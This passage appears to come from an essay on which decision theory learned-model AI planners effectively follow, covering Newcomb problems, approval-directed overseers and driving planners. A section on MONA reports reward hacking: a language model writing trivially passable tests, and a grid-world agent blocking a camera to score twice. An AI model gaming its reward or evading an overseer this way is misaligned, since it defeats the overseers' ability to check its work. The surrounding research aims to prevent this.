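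The experiments with baselines instead test what happens when an agent's prior beliefs are wrong. In one of them, the agent chooses between two levers, and in "risky" worlds the lever that gives rewards more often occasionally gives a penalty of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent that put the chance of a risky world at 1% had a median shortfall of 609.6 against the best policy, while the infra-Bayesian agent and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior each had 9.6. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median shortfall of 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. These results don't show that an agent can discover a predictor from experience.

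### Causal with an unusual graph, or causal in name only?

AIXI and ACDT both learn dependencies between choices and predictions from experience, and both compute a sum of the form causal decision theory uses. Whether that makes them causal decision theorists depends on what an arrow in a causal graph must represent.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn gives the best case for saying that the planner is still causal. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), he argues that a causal decision theorist should take one box in Newcomb's problem, though he had defended the opposite since 1976. He separates the decision, a state of mind, from the act that carries it out. If the agent has in effect decided before the predictor looks, then the decision causes both the act and the prediction. A graph that leaves out the decision shows only what he calls a "shadow arrow" from the act to the prediction.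 This arrow represents their common cause, so no causation runs backwards in time.

Spohn doesn't accept every correlation as a reason to act. He says that one should smoke in the usual smoking story, but that if the desire to smoke itself caused cancer, one should not have the desire, and so should not smoke. He concedes that part of his account of Newcomb's problem is weak, because it requires people to have been committed to one box all along without ever having thought about it. This is less strange for software, because a deterministic planner with fixed code, a fixed model and a known history has a settled output before it runs, and a predictor can compute it.

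MacDermott and colleagues' mechanised causal graphs show what a shadow arrow leaves out. They give each variable a second node for the mechanism that determines it. The mechanism behind the act is the agent's decision rule, and the predictor's mechanism depends on that rule:

```
decision rule  →  act
decision rule  →  predictor's mechanism  →  prediction
```

In this graph, CDT sets the act and FDT sets the decision rule. A model that has learned "one box, therefore money" replaces the path from the act back to the rule and forward to the prediction with a single arrow.

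Calling this CDT is a problem because we could do the same for any model. We can draw one arrow from the action to the outcome and attach whatever probabilities `model(h, a)` returns. In this graph, as inside a neural network, setting the action is the same as conditioning on it, so the planner maximises causal expected utility by definition. The planner that left home to hug a bear would qualify, as would planners that take one box or both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Sjölander's definition of CDT permits this reading because it is relative to the agent's own model. On this reading, the by-construction argument can't fail, but we can no longer use it to predict what any planner will choose.

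The label "causal" becomes somewhat informative again if an arrow in the graph has to predict what happens when somebody overrides the act. In the earlier example with recorded intentions, the agent intended to take both boxes but took only one 500 times, and found nothing each time. An arrow from the intention to the money predicts these results correctly, while an arrow from the act to the money does not. If the planner's graph has the arrow from the intention, the planner takes both boxes when it sets its act and one box when it sets its intention.

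If the predictor foresees the overrides too, an arrow from the act to the money passes this test. The remaining objection is that the arrow points backwards in time, which a defender of CDT will say is enough to rule it out. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, uses Newcomb problems to motivate a modest subjectivism about causation itself, and someone who accepts that view has less reason to insist on a physical test.

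The two readings also come apart in the choices they predict. MacDermott and colleagues define a theory that sets the act in a graph with arrows for shared computation, and that takes the agent's observations into account. They call it updateful FDT, and it is a good match for "CDT with an unusual graph". The last row below is a planner that looks one round ahead, with a model trained on what followed each action in the situation at hand:

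| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Dilemma with a copy | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT, physical causes only | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect | Refuse |
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Pay |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Refuse |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate | Refuse |
| Planner with a learned model | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate | Pay |

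Newcomb's problem and the copy show only that the planner doesn't restrict itself to physical causes. XOR blackmail separates the unusual-graph reading from the evidential one, and the planner pays, as the evidential reading predicts. Its model has learned from houses that received letters that refusing to pay is correlated with termites, and it has no separate variable for what the letter reveals. A defender of the unusual graph could add an arrow from paying to the termites. That arrow implies that owners who pay have termites less often, but 10% of their houses are infested, the same rate as everyone else's.

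## Does it matter whether the planner inserts an action, a plan or a policy?

Most of the planners discussed so far compare single actions. But the value of entering the forest depends on what the agent does when it meets the bear, so a planner that looks several steps ahead needs an assumption about its own later actions. The planner's loop can insert one action at a time and extend the history with each predicted observation. It can also insert a plan, which here means a list of actions fixed in advance, or a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every history the agent might reach.

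### The cost of fixing a plan in advance

In FuzzyBear, the best fixed plan that enters the forest is to hug whatever appears, which is worth 0.25 on average. A policy that looks at the bear first and hugs only teddies is worth 0.5. Engineers call planning with fixed sequences open-loop and planning with responses to observations closed-loop. As Rezende and colleagues point out, correct interventional predictions don't close the gap between 0.25 and 0.5, because an agent that commits to hugging does get 0.25 on average.

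Open-loop and closed-loop planners can choose different first actions. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which an agent moves up or down twice. Starting with down guarantees 20. Starting with up leads to one of two places with equal probability. One second move then earns 30 and the other earns nothing, but which move earns 30 depends on the place. Each fixed plan that starts with up has an expected value of 15, so an open-loop planner starts with down. A closed-loop planner starts with up, sees where it is, and always earns 30.

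Engineers use open-loop search because a closed-loop tree needs a branch for every possible observation. The open-loop planner in *Adaptive Thompson Sampling Stacks for Memory Bounded Open-Loop Planning* (2019) stores only one distribution over actions for each future time step, but according to the paper, open-loop planning generally converges to suboptimal solutions when outcomes are random.

### Two evidential theories, one causal theory

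Whether the planner inserts an action or a policy also affects what counts as evidence. Everitt and colleagues extend both decision theories to sequences of choices and find two natural versions of EDT but only one of CDT.

Let h be the history so far, π the agent's policy, and a = π(h) the action that the policy gives next. The agent then observes y, which has utility U(y), and the history becomes h a y. V(h) is the total utility that the agent expects from h until a fixed final step, after which it is zero:

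```
action-evidential:   V(h)  =  Σ_y  P(y | h, a)            ·  [ U(y) + V(h a y) ]

policy-evidential:   V(h)  =  Σ_y  P(y | h, a, π_later)   ·  [ U(y) + V(h a y) ]

causal:              V(h)  =  Σ_y  P(y | h, do(a))        ·  [ U(y) + V(h a y) ]
```

The symbol π_later stands for the event that every later action is the one π gives for the history up to that point. All three versions still treat past actions as evidence. The action-evidential agent also treats the action it is about to take as evidence, and the policy-evidential agent does the same with its whole future policy.

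Each version also requires the policy to be time-consistent, meaning that at every history it must give the action with the highest value at that point. An agent therefore can't improve its prospects by planning an action that it would later reject.

Everitt and colleagues prove that setting all the later actions too does not produce a different causal version. The do-operator removes the factors P(a | s) for the later actions, and only through these factors could those actions be evidence about the hidden state s. The remaining factors are the probabilities of later observations, which sum to one.

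### The kitten and the doctor

Everitt and colleagues show the difference with a sequential variant of the smoking story. Half of all agents carry a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent can first pay a doctor 4 to remove any infection, and an untreated infection lowers its payoff by 10. Healthy agents that skip the doctor always meet a kitten. Infected agents that skip the doctor meet it only 20% of the time and otherwise fall ill immediately. Petting the kitten adds 1 to the payoff, and 80% of infected agents pet it, compared with 20% of healthy ones.

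Of 1,000 agents that skip the doctor, the model expects:

| | Fall ill at once | Pet the kitten | Leave the kitten alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected (500) | 400 | 80 | 20 |
| Healthy (500) | 0 | 100 | 400 |

The action-evidential agent expects to fall ill at once with probability 0.4. If it does meet a kitten, it will leave it alone, because only 20 of the 420 agents that do so are infected, against 80 of the 180 that pet. The causal agent would pet the kitten, since petting doesn't cause the infection, and it puts the chance of infection after meeting one at 100 in 600. Their values for skipping the doctor are

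```
action-evidential:   0.4 × (−10)  +  0.6 × (−10 × 20/420)       =  −4.29
causal:              0.4 × (−10)  +  0.6 × (1 − 10 × 100/600)   =  −4.40
```

Seeing the doctor costs 4, so both agents go. The policy-evidential agent stays away because it values skipping the visit at −3.55, which is better than −4. Everitt and colleagues explain that it treats its intention to leave kittens alone as evidence that it is healthy.

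The calculation reaches this verdict only because of a technicality. It keeps the histories that are consistent with the policy, which removes the 180 agents that petted the kitten. It also removes 200 of the 400 that fell ill at once, because the formal model has them take a second, meaningless action that matches the policy half the time. Of the 620 agents left, 220 are infected, so skipping the doctor is worth −3.55. Without the meaningless action, all 400 would remain, because an agent that never meets a kitten can't violate a policy about kittens. Of the 820 agents left, 420 would then be infected. Skipping the doctor would be worth −5.12, and the policy-evidential agent would go to the doctor too.

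The intuitive argument works better if the agent conditions on what it would do if it met a kitten, whether or not it meets one. Only 20% of infected agents would leave the kitten alone, compared with 80% of healthy ones. Conditioning on being an agent that would leave it alone therefore lowers the chance of infection to 20%, and skipping the doctor is then worth −2. But this requires a variable for the agent's disposition, and behavioural records don't show how agents that never met a kitten would have treated one.

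### Which planner computes which value?

A planner with an ordinary learned model is action-evidential if its tree branches on observations as well as actions and it calls `model(h, a)` at each step. Each prediction depends on past actions and the next action, but not on later ones. Wyeth and Hutter's joint AIXI plans this way. Wyeth and Hutter call its rule "somewhat short-sighted" because the agent doesn't condition on its intended future decisions.

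In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) adopt the action-evidential rule for agents that predict their own actions along with their observations. They adopt it because it lets similar agents cooperate in ways that CDT rules out, and because it suits current foundation models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily allow causal interventions. They don't use the policy-evidential rule because they consider it hard to formalise in their setting.

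A planner that scores a fixed sequence of actions with a single prediction, P(y | h, a₀, a₁), comes close to the policy-evidential calculation. It treats the later action a₁ as evidence about what happened before it, and in effect evaluates a policy that ignores observations. MuZero's usual tree belongs in this group even though it adds actions one at a time, because it has no branches for observations.

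A search over policies can compute either evidential value. If it simulates each policy one step at a time, it gets the action-evidential value. If it averages over complete recorded histories that match the policy, it gets the policy-evidential one. In the forest, with data from the old agent that hugged 90% of teddies and 10% of grizzlies, the two methods give:

| Policy in the forest | Simulated step by step | Averaged over matching histories |
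|---|---|---|
| Hug whatever appears | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| Hug teddies, run from grizzlies | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Run from whatever appears | 0 | 0 |

The 0.85 is again the ordinary model's biased prediction. Everitt and colleagues consider a similar distortion, in which an agent tries to make rain less likely by resolving to do something improbable if it rains. They answer that most such policies aren't time-consistent, because the agent would usually prefer a different action once it was raining. Requiring time consistency also rules out hugging grizzlies. The best remaining policy is worth 0.5, so a proper policy-evidential agent stays at home, which is worth 0.6.

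So the planner that left home treated a later hug as evidence, and it also considered a plan that it would want to abandon if it met a grizzly. Action-evidential and causal agents agree when chance settles the matter only after the agent has chosen, as it does here, but Everitt and colleagues note that a policy-evidential calculation can still differ from both.

### Planning again after every step

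Planners that use model-predictive control search again before they finish carrying out a plan. *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation* (2015) cites a theorem that replanning at every step does at least as well, in expectation, as carrying out the best fixed sequence to the end. In the forest, replanning raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, because a planner whose plan was to hug whatever appeared can choose a different action when it sees a grizzly.

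Replanning doesn't correct the first choice, however, because the planner values the first action by assuming a later action that it won't always take. If staying at home were worth 0.4, an open-loop planner with interventional predictions would expect only 0.25 from the forest and stay at home, although it would get 0.5 in the forest after replanning. If staying at home were worth 0.6, the same planner with the ordinary model would make the opposite mistake. It would expect 0.85 from the forest, go there, and get 0.5 after replanning.

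This matters more in a version of Newcomb's problem from Everitt and colleagues, where the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing and the predictor is right 99% of the time. The policy "look, then take one box" has a policy-evidential value of $990,000, the same as taking one box without looking. If a planner breaks the tie by looking, it takes both boxes when it plans again, as it would if they had been transparent from the start. It has then followed the policy "look, then take both", which has a policy-evidential value of $11,000. A time-consistent evidential agent foresees that it would change its mind, so it doesn't look. A causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it takes both boxes either way.

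A planner can change its mind for reasons unrelated to evidence. Everitt and colleagues note that a planner is time-inconsistent if it always looks the same number of steps ahead, as model-predictive control usually does. Suppose a prize starts at $1 and grows by $1 each day until the agent takes it. A planner that considers only today and tomorrow will always prefer to take the prize tomorrow, so it never takes it. Causal and evidential planners both make this mistake, and a fixed final day prevents it.

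Another remedy is to predict the later actions instead of assuming a plan. Leaving out discounting, the simplest planner that Meulemans and colleagues describe computes

```
value(a)  =  Σ_y  P(y | h, a)  ·  [ U(y) + V_self(h a y) ]
```

V_self is the expected utility if later actions follow the agent's learned model of its own behaviour. An agent whose self-model predicts that it will hug teddies and run from grizzlies gives the forest its correct value of 0.5. Early in training, the self-model may predict worse behaviour than a longer search would find. But it keeps learning from the planner's choices, so each round of planning builds on the improvements of earlier rounds. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, the planner's behaviour approaches that of an optimal infinite-horizon planner.

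### Which differences remain with interventional predictions?

If every prediction the planner uses is interventional, its actions provide no evidence about hidden facts, whether it considers one action or a whole policy. The three recursions then give the same values. In the forest, "hug whatever appears" is worth 0.25 by either method in the table. The planner goes to the doctor in the parasite example, and it has no reason to avoid looking into Newcomb's opaque box.

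The gap between 0.25 and 0.5 remains, because it depends on whether the agent can respond to what it sees. A planner with a sliding horizon also still cannot collect the growing prize.

Setting a policy can also differ from setting actions even when both predictions are interventional. In the proof that CDT has only one sequential form, each action is set at the time the agent takes it. But if engineers install a policy that the predictor reads before filling the box, they also change the prediction, as in MacDermott and colleagues' mechanised graphs. Installing a one-box policy is then the better choice even by causal standards.

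A causal planner can exploit this if one of its actions comes early enough. Everitt and colleagues offer the agent a contract that costs $300,000 and fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. Signing before the prediction causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, so the causal agent signs, takes one box and gets $700,000, compared with the $501,000 it expects without the contract. Both evidential agents refuse to sign because they expect to take one box anyway.

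## Can the way outcomes are scored override the planner's decision theory?

So far, the planner has had a formula U for what each outcome is worth. Many AI systems have no such formula and rely on a score from a human overseer or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict how good an action or result is. If the scorer can't see everything that matters, its score is an estimate of U, which could be either E[U | a] or E[U | do(a)]. The system's decision theory can therefore depend on how outcomes are scored as well as on the search.

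Oesterheld works out which of the two theories then determines behaviour. He studies approval-directed agents, which choose the action they expect an overseer to score highest. He intends them as a model of reinforcement learning, with the reward function as the overseer.

### The overseer's estimate

In Oesterheld's causal graph, the action has causes in the agent's past and effects in its future. The overseer sees the action a and perhaps an observation o of the world. She may also have private information e about how to compute the score, such as human values that nobody could express in the agent's code. He assumes that she knows everything the agent knows. She and the agent can each follow either theory:

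```
evidential overseer:   r = E[U | e, o, a]
causal overseer:       r = E[U | e, o, do(a)]

evidential agent:      maximises E[r | a]
causal agent:          maximises E[r | do(a)]
```

Suppose an overseer who believes in CDT can't see the money in Newcomb's problem, the predictor is right 90% of the time, and the agent has just taken both boxes. Her best estimate of the agent's winnings is $101,000, but it would have been $900,000 if the agent had taken one box. She accepts both numbers because she makes her estimate after the agent has acted. But if she reports these estimates as scores, she gives the agent a reason to take one box, which she thinks is the wrong choice.

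To make the agent take both boxes, she has to use the causal formula. If she assigns a prior probability of 0.5 to the box being full, she must report $501,000 for taking both boxes and $500,000 for taking one. Each score then differs by $400,000 from what she believes the agent won. Oesterheld thinks she would probably accept this, since her main aim is to get the agent to choose correctly.

### If the overseer sees the payoff

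In one version of the problem, the overseer eventually sees how much money the agent made. The action then tells her nothing more about U, and her two formulas give the same score:

```
E[U | e, o, a]  =  E[U | e, o, do(a)]  =  E[U | e, o]
```

She doesn't have to observe U completely for this to hold, but the observation must make the action irrelevant under both formulas. Even if an observation reveals everything the action caused, the action could still be evidence about something else.

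The agent has to choose before it knows what she will see, so it averages over her possible observations. By the law of total expectation, the average of the estimates she might make later equals the estimate without the extra information. The overseer therefore drops out of the calculation:

```

one box     both boxes
evidential agent:  E[r | a]     = E[U | a]        900,000     101,000
causal agent:      E[r | do(a)] = E[U | do(a)]    500,000     501,000
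```

The evidential agent takes one box and the causal agent takes both, whichever formula the overseer uses.

### If the overseer sees only the action

In the other version, the boxes and the predictor are the same, but somebody secretly spends the winnings on whatever U values. The overseer never learns the amount, so she has to estimate it from the agent's choice. The score now depends only on the action and her private information, and nothing else in the graph connects the action to the score. Setting the action and observing it therefore lead to the same prediction, E[r | do(a)] = E[r | a], and the agent's own theory no longer matters:

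```

one box     both boxes
evidential overseer:  E[r | a] = E[U | a]         900,000     101,000
causal overseer:      E[r | a] = E[U | do(a)]     500,000     501,000
```

This derivation assumes that the overseer's private information is independent of the agent's action. If she had a private tip about the opaque box, an evidential agent could treat its choice as evidence about the tip, and the agent's own decision theory would matter again.

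According to Oesterheld, Paul Christiano, whose 2014 proposal the model formalises, had already mentioned that the overseer's theory prevails in this version, but hadn't proved it. The eight combinations come out like this:

| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the payoff | Overseer sees only the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | CDT | CDT, both boxes | CDT, both boxes |
| CDT | EDT | CDT, both boxes | EDT, one box |
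| EDT | CDT | EDT, one box | CDT, both boxes |
| EDT | EDT | EDT, one box | EDT, one box |

### A causal planner with an evidential score

The same result holds for the planner with an explicit belief state b(s), which is the best case for the by-construction argument. Replacing its utility formula with an action-only score gives

```
formula for U:       value(a)  =  Σ_s b(s) · Σ_y T(y | s, a) · U(y)

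action-only score:   value(a)  =  Σ_s b(s) · score(a)  =  score(a)
```

The probabilities in the belief state add up to one, so they disappear from the second line. If the score is E[U | a], the planner takes one box. It still holds its beliefs fixed while it compares actions, and it is a causal decision theorist with respect to the score, because taking one box causes a score of $900,000. But it behaves as EDT recommends with respect to the money. We therefore have to specify which quantity a planner is supposed to maximise before we can say which decision theory it follows.

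A reward model is likely to use the evidential formula even if nobody chose that formula. If engineers fit the model to the records of the 10,000 people who played Newcomb's problem, it learns the same two averages as the world model did, so it scores taking one box higher than taking both.

A reward model can also learn stale correlations. If it were trained on the old forest agent's visits, it would score "visit the forest, then hug" at 0.85, so a planner that relied on this score would leave home even if its world model predicted the bears correctly. Random actions or backdoor adjustment would have to correct the reward model as well as the world model.

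Even if the planner predicts an outcome for every candidate action and the reward model scores that outcome, the score may in effect depend only on the action. Suppose the world model generates an image of the agent walking away with a closed box, and the reward model estimates the agent's winnings from the image. The image shows which boxes the agent took but not what they contain, so the estimate is in effect a score for the action alone.

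Oesterheld's assumption that the overseer knows whatever the agent knows also matters here. Suppose the agent has glimpsed the million in the opaque box, and the overseer doesn't know this. Causal and evidential decision theory now both recommend taking both boxes, but the overseer's evidential scores are still $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, so the agent takes one box and gives up $1,000.

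### Overseers who sometimes check

Oesterheld proves his results only for the two extremes and notes that a real overseer may learn something from both the action and the world. A simple mixture shows what can happen in between. Suppose that an evidential overseer checks the money with probability q, whatever the agent does, and otherwise scores the action alone. A causal planner then computes

```
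value(a)     =  q · E[U | do(a)]  +  (1 − q) · E[U | a]

one box:        q · 500,000       +  (1 − q) · 900,000
both boxes:     q · 501,000       +  (1 − q) · 101,000
```

A causal agent with an evidential overseer takes one box unless the overseer checks more than 799 times in 800. An evidential agent with a causal overseer takes one box as long as the overseer checks more than once in 800 times. The evidential theory determines the choice at almost every checking rate because the two choices differ by $799,000 under its formula and by only $1,000 under the causal formula. With other payoffs, these thresholds could be quite different.

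Oesterheld concludes that designers who want to leave decision theory to the overseer should make sure she assigns the score before she observes anything new about the world. This will make her scores less accurate, which may slow the agent's learning. If she looks at both the action and the world, designers have to align her decision theory with the agent's. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* says an advantage of approval-directed agents is that their designers need not commit to a particular formulation of decision theory. This holds when the overseer scores only the action, but if she waits for the outcome, the agent's decision theory applies instead of hers.

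### Approval without outcomes in current research

Some AI researchers already keep outcomes out of the score, for reasons unrelated to Newcomb's problem. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind training method meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers don't want. In one experiment, a language model writes test cases for a program and then writes the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass.

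MONA trains the agent to maximise only the reward for its current step plus an overseer's approval, which is based on the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The approval must not depend on observing what the action led to, because Farquhar and colleagues find that agents can otherwise learn to hack the reward over several steps again.

The MONA paper doesn't discuss decision theory, but Oesterheld's result suggests what its design would do in a Newcomb-like problem. The overseer's approval would make the agent's choices depend on the overseer's decision theory, while any part of the immediate reward that comes from observing the world would let the agent's own decision theory affect them. Oesterheld's proof covers only single decisions, and MONA is meant for tasks with several steps, although training on one step at a time brings it closer to the case he analyzes.

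MONA's overseer can be anything from a hand-written rule to a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested trained overseers in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera and then score twice. In the data released with MONA, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with this hack in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with exact approval never did. Heath replaced the exact approval with two classifiers that estimate how likely the intended behaviour and the hack are, given the time, state and action, and used the difference between the two estimates as the score.

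With the best of these trained overseers, the agent also did no hacking, but it did what its designers intended only 11.9% of the time, against 99.9% with exact approval. Heath attributes this to too little training, since the pilot runs had at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well such overseers could eventually work, but it is an example of engineers building a score out of conditional predictions. The classifiers in this grid world receive the state, which leaves little room for hidden confounders. If they saw less of their environment, they could learn the same correlations as a world model.

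### Learning, copies and simulations

Oesterheld's analysis covers single decisions, including the choice of a whole policy, and takes the agent's model of the world as given. Bell and colleagues, who include Oesterheld, point out that it leaves out learning, and their results suggest that learning matters most when the score comes from the outcome. In that case, if learners that assign values to actions keep exploring, they can settle only on taking both boxes, whereas learners in earlier work that assign values to whole policies converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. So when the overseer sees the payoff, "the agent's decision theory" may depend on whether the learner assigns values to actions or to whole policies.

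With fixed action-only scores of $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both, the reward for each action no longer depends on the learner's policy, so even a learner that values actions can settle on one box. But if the predictor reads the agent's intentions and engineers keep retraining the reward model on the latest choices, the scores can shift in favour of both boxes, as the retrained world model's predictions did.

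No later work seems to dispute the two main results or extend the proofs to sequences of decisions. The most important case that Oesterheld sets aside is a game between copies. Two copies' choices remain correlated even when everyone knows their shared source code, and standard causal graphs can't represent this. He suggests adding a node for the shared algorithm's output and treating it as a common cause, so that his proofs apply directly. If we instead add non-causal links to the graph, CDT needs a new definition. He expects the results to hold in that case too but doesn't prove it.

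MacDermott and colleagues show why the choice of graph matters for a causal overseer. Setting an agent's policy could mean changing what its source code compiles into on one machine, which leaves its copy alone (the physical interpretation), or changing what the code compiles into everywhere (the logical interpretation). In the game where each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, a causal overseer scores defection higher under the physical interpretation and cooperation higher under the logical one. An evidential overseer scores cooperation higher with either graph. If the score depends only on the planner's own action, the planner chooses whichever action the overseer scores higher.

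Even where the table's result is CDT, the agent may take only one box. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider an agent that thinks it may be in a simulation the predictor is using to make its forecast. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the real box. Suppose the simulation is exact and the agent cares about the money its real counterpart receives. Taking one box is then the better causal choice if the agent puts the chance of being simulated above about 0.1%, because the possible gain is $1,000,000 and the possible loss is only $1,000. A causal overseer who scores only the action would have to decide whether her estimate should include the possibility that the agent is simulated.

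## Does the problem appear in planners for vehicles, robots and language agents?

A self-driving car must choose its next move while other drivers are choosing theirs, and it can't see everything they are responding to. Many driving planners handle this by search. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes one that generates about 10 to 30 candidate trajectories, each five seconds long. For each candidate, a network predicts how the surrounding vehicles will move, and a scoring function rates the result for speed, comfort and safety. The planner picks the highest-rated candidate. This is the same loop as before, with trajectories as the actions.

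### Predicting a reaction to a plan

Older driving software often predicted how other vehicles would move and then planned around them, as if they would not react to the car. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained a network that also takes a planned trajectory as input, so that it could answer questions of the form "If I take action X, what will agent B do?"

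The training data came from the equivalent of 18 years of continuous driving. For each training example, the researchers picked one recorded vehicle at random and, 95% of the time, gave the network the trajectory that vehicle then followed. The network predicted how the surrounding vehicles would move. Providing the trajectory reduced the average distance error from 3.486 to 3.142, or about 10%.

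Some of this gain comes from real reactions, such as a car braking because another pulled in front of it. But a recorded trajectory is also evidence of what its driver saw, and a planner that inserts its own trajectory hasn't seen the same things.

### A junction with a willing driver

Suppose a car is waiting to join a busy road. The next driver on that road is willing to yield 60% of the time, and shows it with a nod that the cameras don't record. Human drivers at this junction see the nod. They enter 95% of the time when the other driver is willing and 5% of the time otherwise. To begin with, suppose that entering has no influence on whether the other driver yields. Of 1,000 recorded encounters:

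| | Other driver yields | Other driver does not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driver enters | 570 | 20 |
| Recorded driver waits | 30 | 380 |

A model trained on these records predicts that if the car enters, the other driver yields with probability 570/590, about 97%. The correct probability is 60% when the decision to enter is made by a planner that can't see the nod.

Suppose entering safely is worth 1, a near miss −3, and waiting 0. Entering is then worthwhile if the other driver yields more than 75% of the time. The planner with the ordinary model calculates a value of 0.86 for entering, so it enters, but the true value is −0.6.

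Entering may also have a real effect. Suppose that half of the unwilling drivers give way when a car pulls out in front of them:

| Probability that the other driver yields | Ordinary model, enter | Ordinary model, wait | Interventional, enter | Interventional, wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering has no effect | 97% | 7% | 60% | 60% |
| Half of the unwilling drivers give way | 98% | 7% | 80% | 60% |

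In the second row, entering raises the chance of yielding by 20 percentage points, but the ordinary model estimates a rise of 91 points. Entering is now worth 0.2, so the planner should enter. A planner that ignores its influence on others would still use 60% and wait. Driving researchers call the extreme form of this excessive caution the frozen robot problem, and conditional prediction is meant to solve it. Here, it removes the excess caution but introduces a larger error in the other direction.

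The correlation with the nod doesn't hold for the planner, because its choice doesn't depend on the nod. An evidential agent that knew this would also use 60% in the first row and 80% in the second. Like the planner that left home to hug a bear, the planner that pulls out at 97% is therefore making a mistake under both causal and evidential decision theory.

Tolstaya and colleagues also use their network to measure how strongly two vehicles interact. Their score is the mutual information between the two trajectories, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, on average. In the first row of the table, the score is 0.69 bits out of a possible 0.97, even though entering has no effect on the other driver. All the influence is from the willing driver to the one who enters. Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which driver influences the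 other. This is a bigger problem for choosing a move than for finding busy scenes in a dataset, one of the uses Tolstaya and colleagues propose.

### When later moves leak into earlier predictions

Conditional prediction can go wrong even if the recordings contain everything the drivers saw. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022), in *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, point out that a model given a whole trajectory treats all of it as something that has been observed. The model then predicts how other drivers behave when the car's later moves are already known, although real drivers can react only to what the car has done so far. With h for the states of a human-driven car and r for those of the robot car, the two predictions from a known starting point are

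```
plan observed:   P(h₁ … h_T | r₁ … r_T)       =  Π_t  P(h_t | h_<t, r₁ … r_T)

plan set:        P(h₁ … h_T | do(r₁ … r_T))   =  Π_t  P(h_t | h_<t, r_<t)
```

The subscript `<t` means all the earlier steps. In the first line, the robot's later moves help to predict the human's earlier ones.

Tang and colleagues simulate a human's car and a robot's car heading for the same point, each 15 metres away. The human is travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot at 5, so the human would get there first. The robot considers accelerating hard to 10 metres per second. In the simulated data, both cars follow a standard model of human driving, and a car in the robot's position rarely accelerates like this unless the other has slowed down. A prediction conditioned on the robot accelerating therefore implies that the human always yields and the cars never collide. When Tang and colleagues made the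 robot accelerate anyway, the human sometimes didn't yield, and the cars sometimes collided. When the human did yield, they braked much later than the conditional prediction suggested.

To look for the same fault in a real system, they tested Trajectron++, a well-known prediction network, on nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They divided six seconds of the robot's future trajectory into three parts and measured how much each part helped to predict other vehicles' movements during the first two seconds. The measure was the Shapley value, which credits an input with the average improvement from adding it to every combination of the others. If the model made interventional predictions, the second and third parts wouldn't help.

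| Part of the robot's trajectory | Original network | Leak blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 seconds | 0.0332 | 0.0156 |
| 2–4 seconds | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| 4–6 seconds | 0.0109 | 0.0000 |

The numbers are average reductions in the error of the final predicted position, and the reductions vary a lot between scenes. In the original network, each later part helps about a third as much as the first. The leak came from one component that summarised the whole trajectory before the network made any prediction, and blocking it reduced the later values to zero.

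Ordinary accuracy tests don't penalise the leak. When the networks were scored on the probability they assigned to the recorded trajectories, the original, leaky network improved by 13.4% over a version that received no plan, while the corrected network improved by only 4.84%. Tang and colleagues didn't test either network in a planner, and they say the leak's consequences are hard to measure without doing so.

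This leak is different from the hidden nod. Blocking the leak stops the model from using the car's later moves, but once the car has begun to enter, the model can still infer that the other driver was probably willing.

### Overwriting the car's own moves

Some 2026 planners avoid the leak by using a network that generates every vehicle's movements step by step. In *INTERACT* (Distelzweig, Look and colleagues, 2026), the network generates a move for each vehicle, and the planner then replaces its own car's move with the planned one before the next step. The planner does this once for each of a small set of driving intentions, such as an early or late lane change, and then refines each plan with the Cross-Entropy Method.

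They describe the overwriting as "exact conditioning" on the plan, but the calculation is closer to an intervention. To condition on the whole plan, the planner would also have to weight each simulated future by how likely the network thought the planned moves were in that future:

```
weight of a simulated future  =  Π_t  P(planned move at t | everything before t in that future)
```

Futures in which the other car slows early would then get more weight, because human drivers are more likely to enter in those futures. Overwriting leaves this factor out, as the do-operator does. Tang and colleagues had noticed that earlier researchers also left it out, because exact conditioning was too hard to compute. Those researchers meant to approximate the conditional prediction but came closer to the prediction a planner needs.

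The calculation is interventional only with respect to what the network represents. At the junction, the network learned from people who had seen the nod, so after the first overwritten move onto the road, it would again predict that the other driver yields about 97% of the time.

Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, give another reason why such planners may be too assertive. A planner that treats its own car as a leader to which all others respond may predict that they will make room. Their planner simulates several possible reactions to each candidate plan and estimates the risk of a collision across those reactions. They report that it was safer and more efficient in simulation than planners that predict first and plan afterwards.

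Mustafa and colleagues also want the car to learn about other drivers by acting. A car that inches forward can see whether the next driver slows down. That reaction makes up for the missing nod because it becomes part of the history before the car has to commit. If the reaction fully reveals the driver's willingness, entering provides no further evidence about it, and the conditional and interventional predictions agree.

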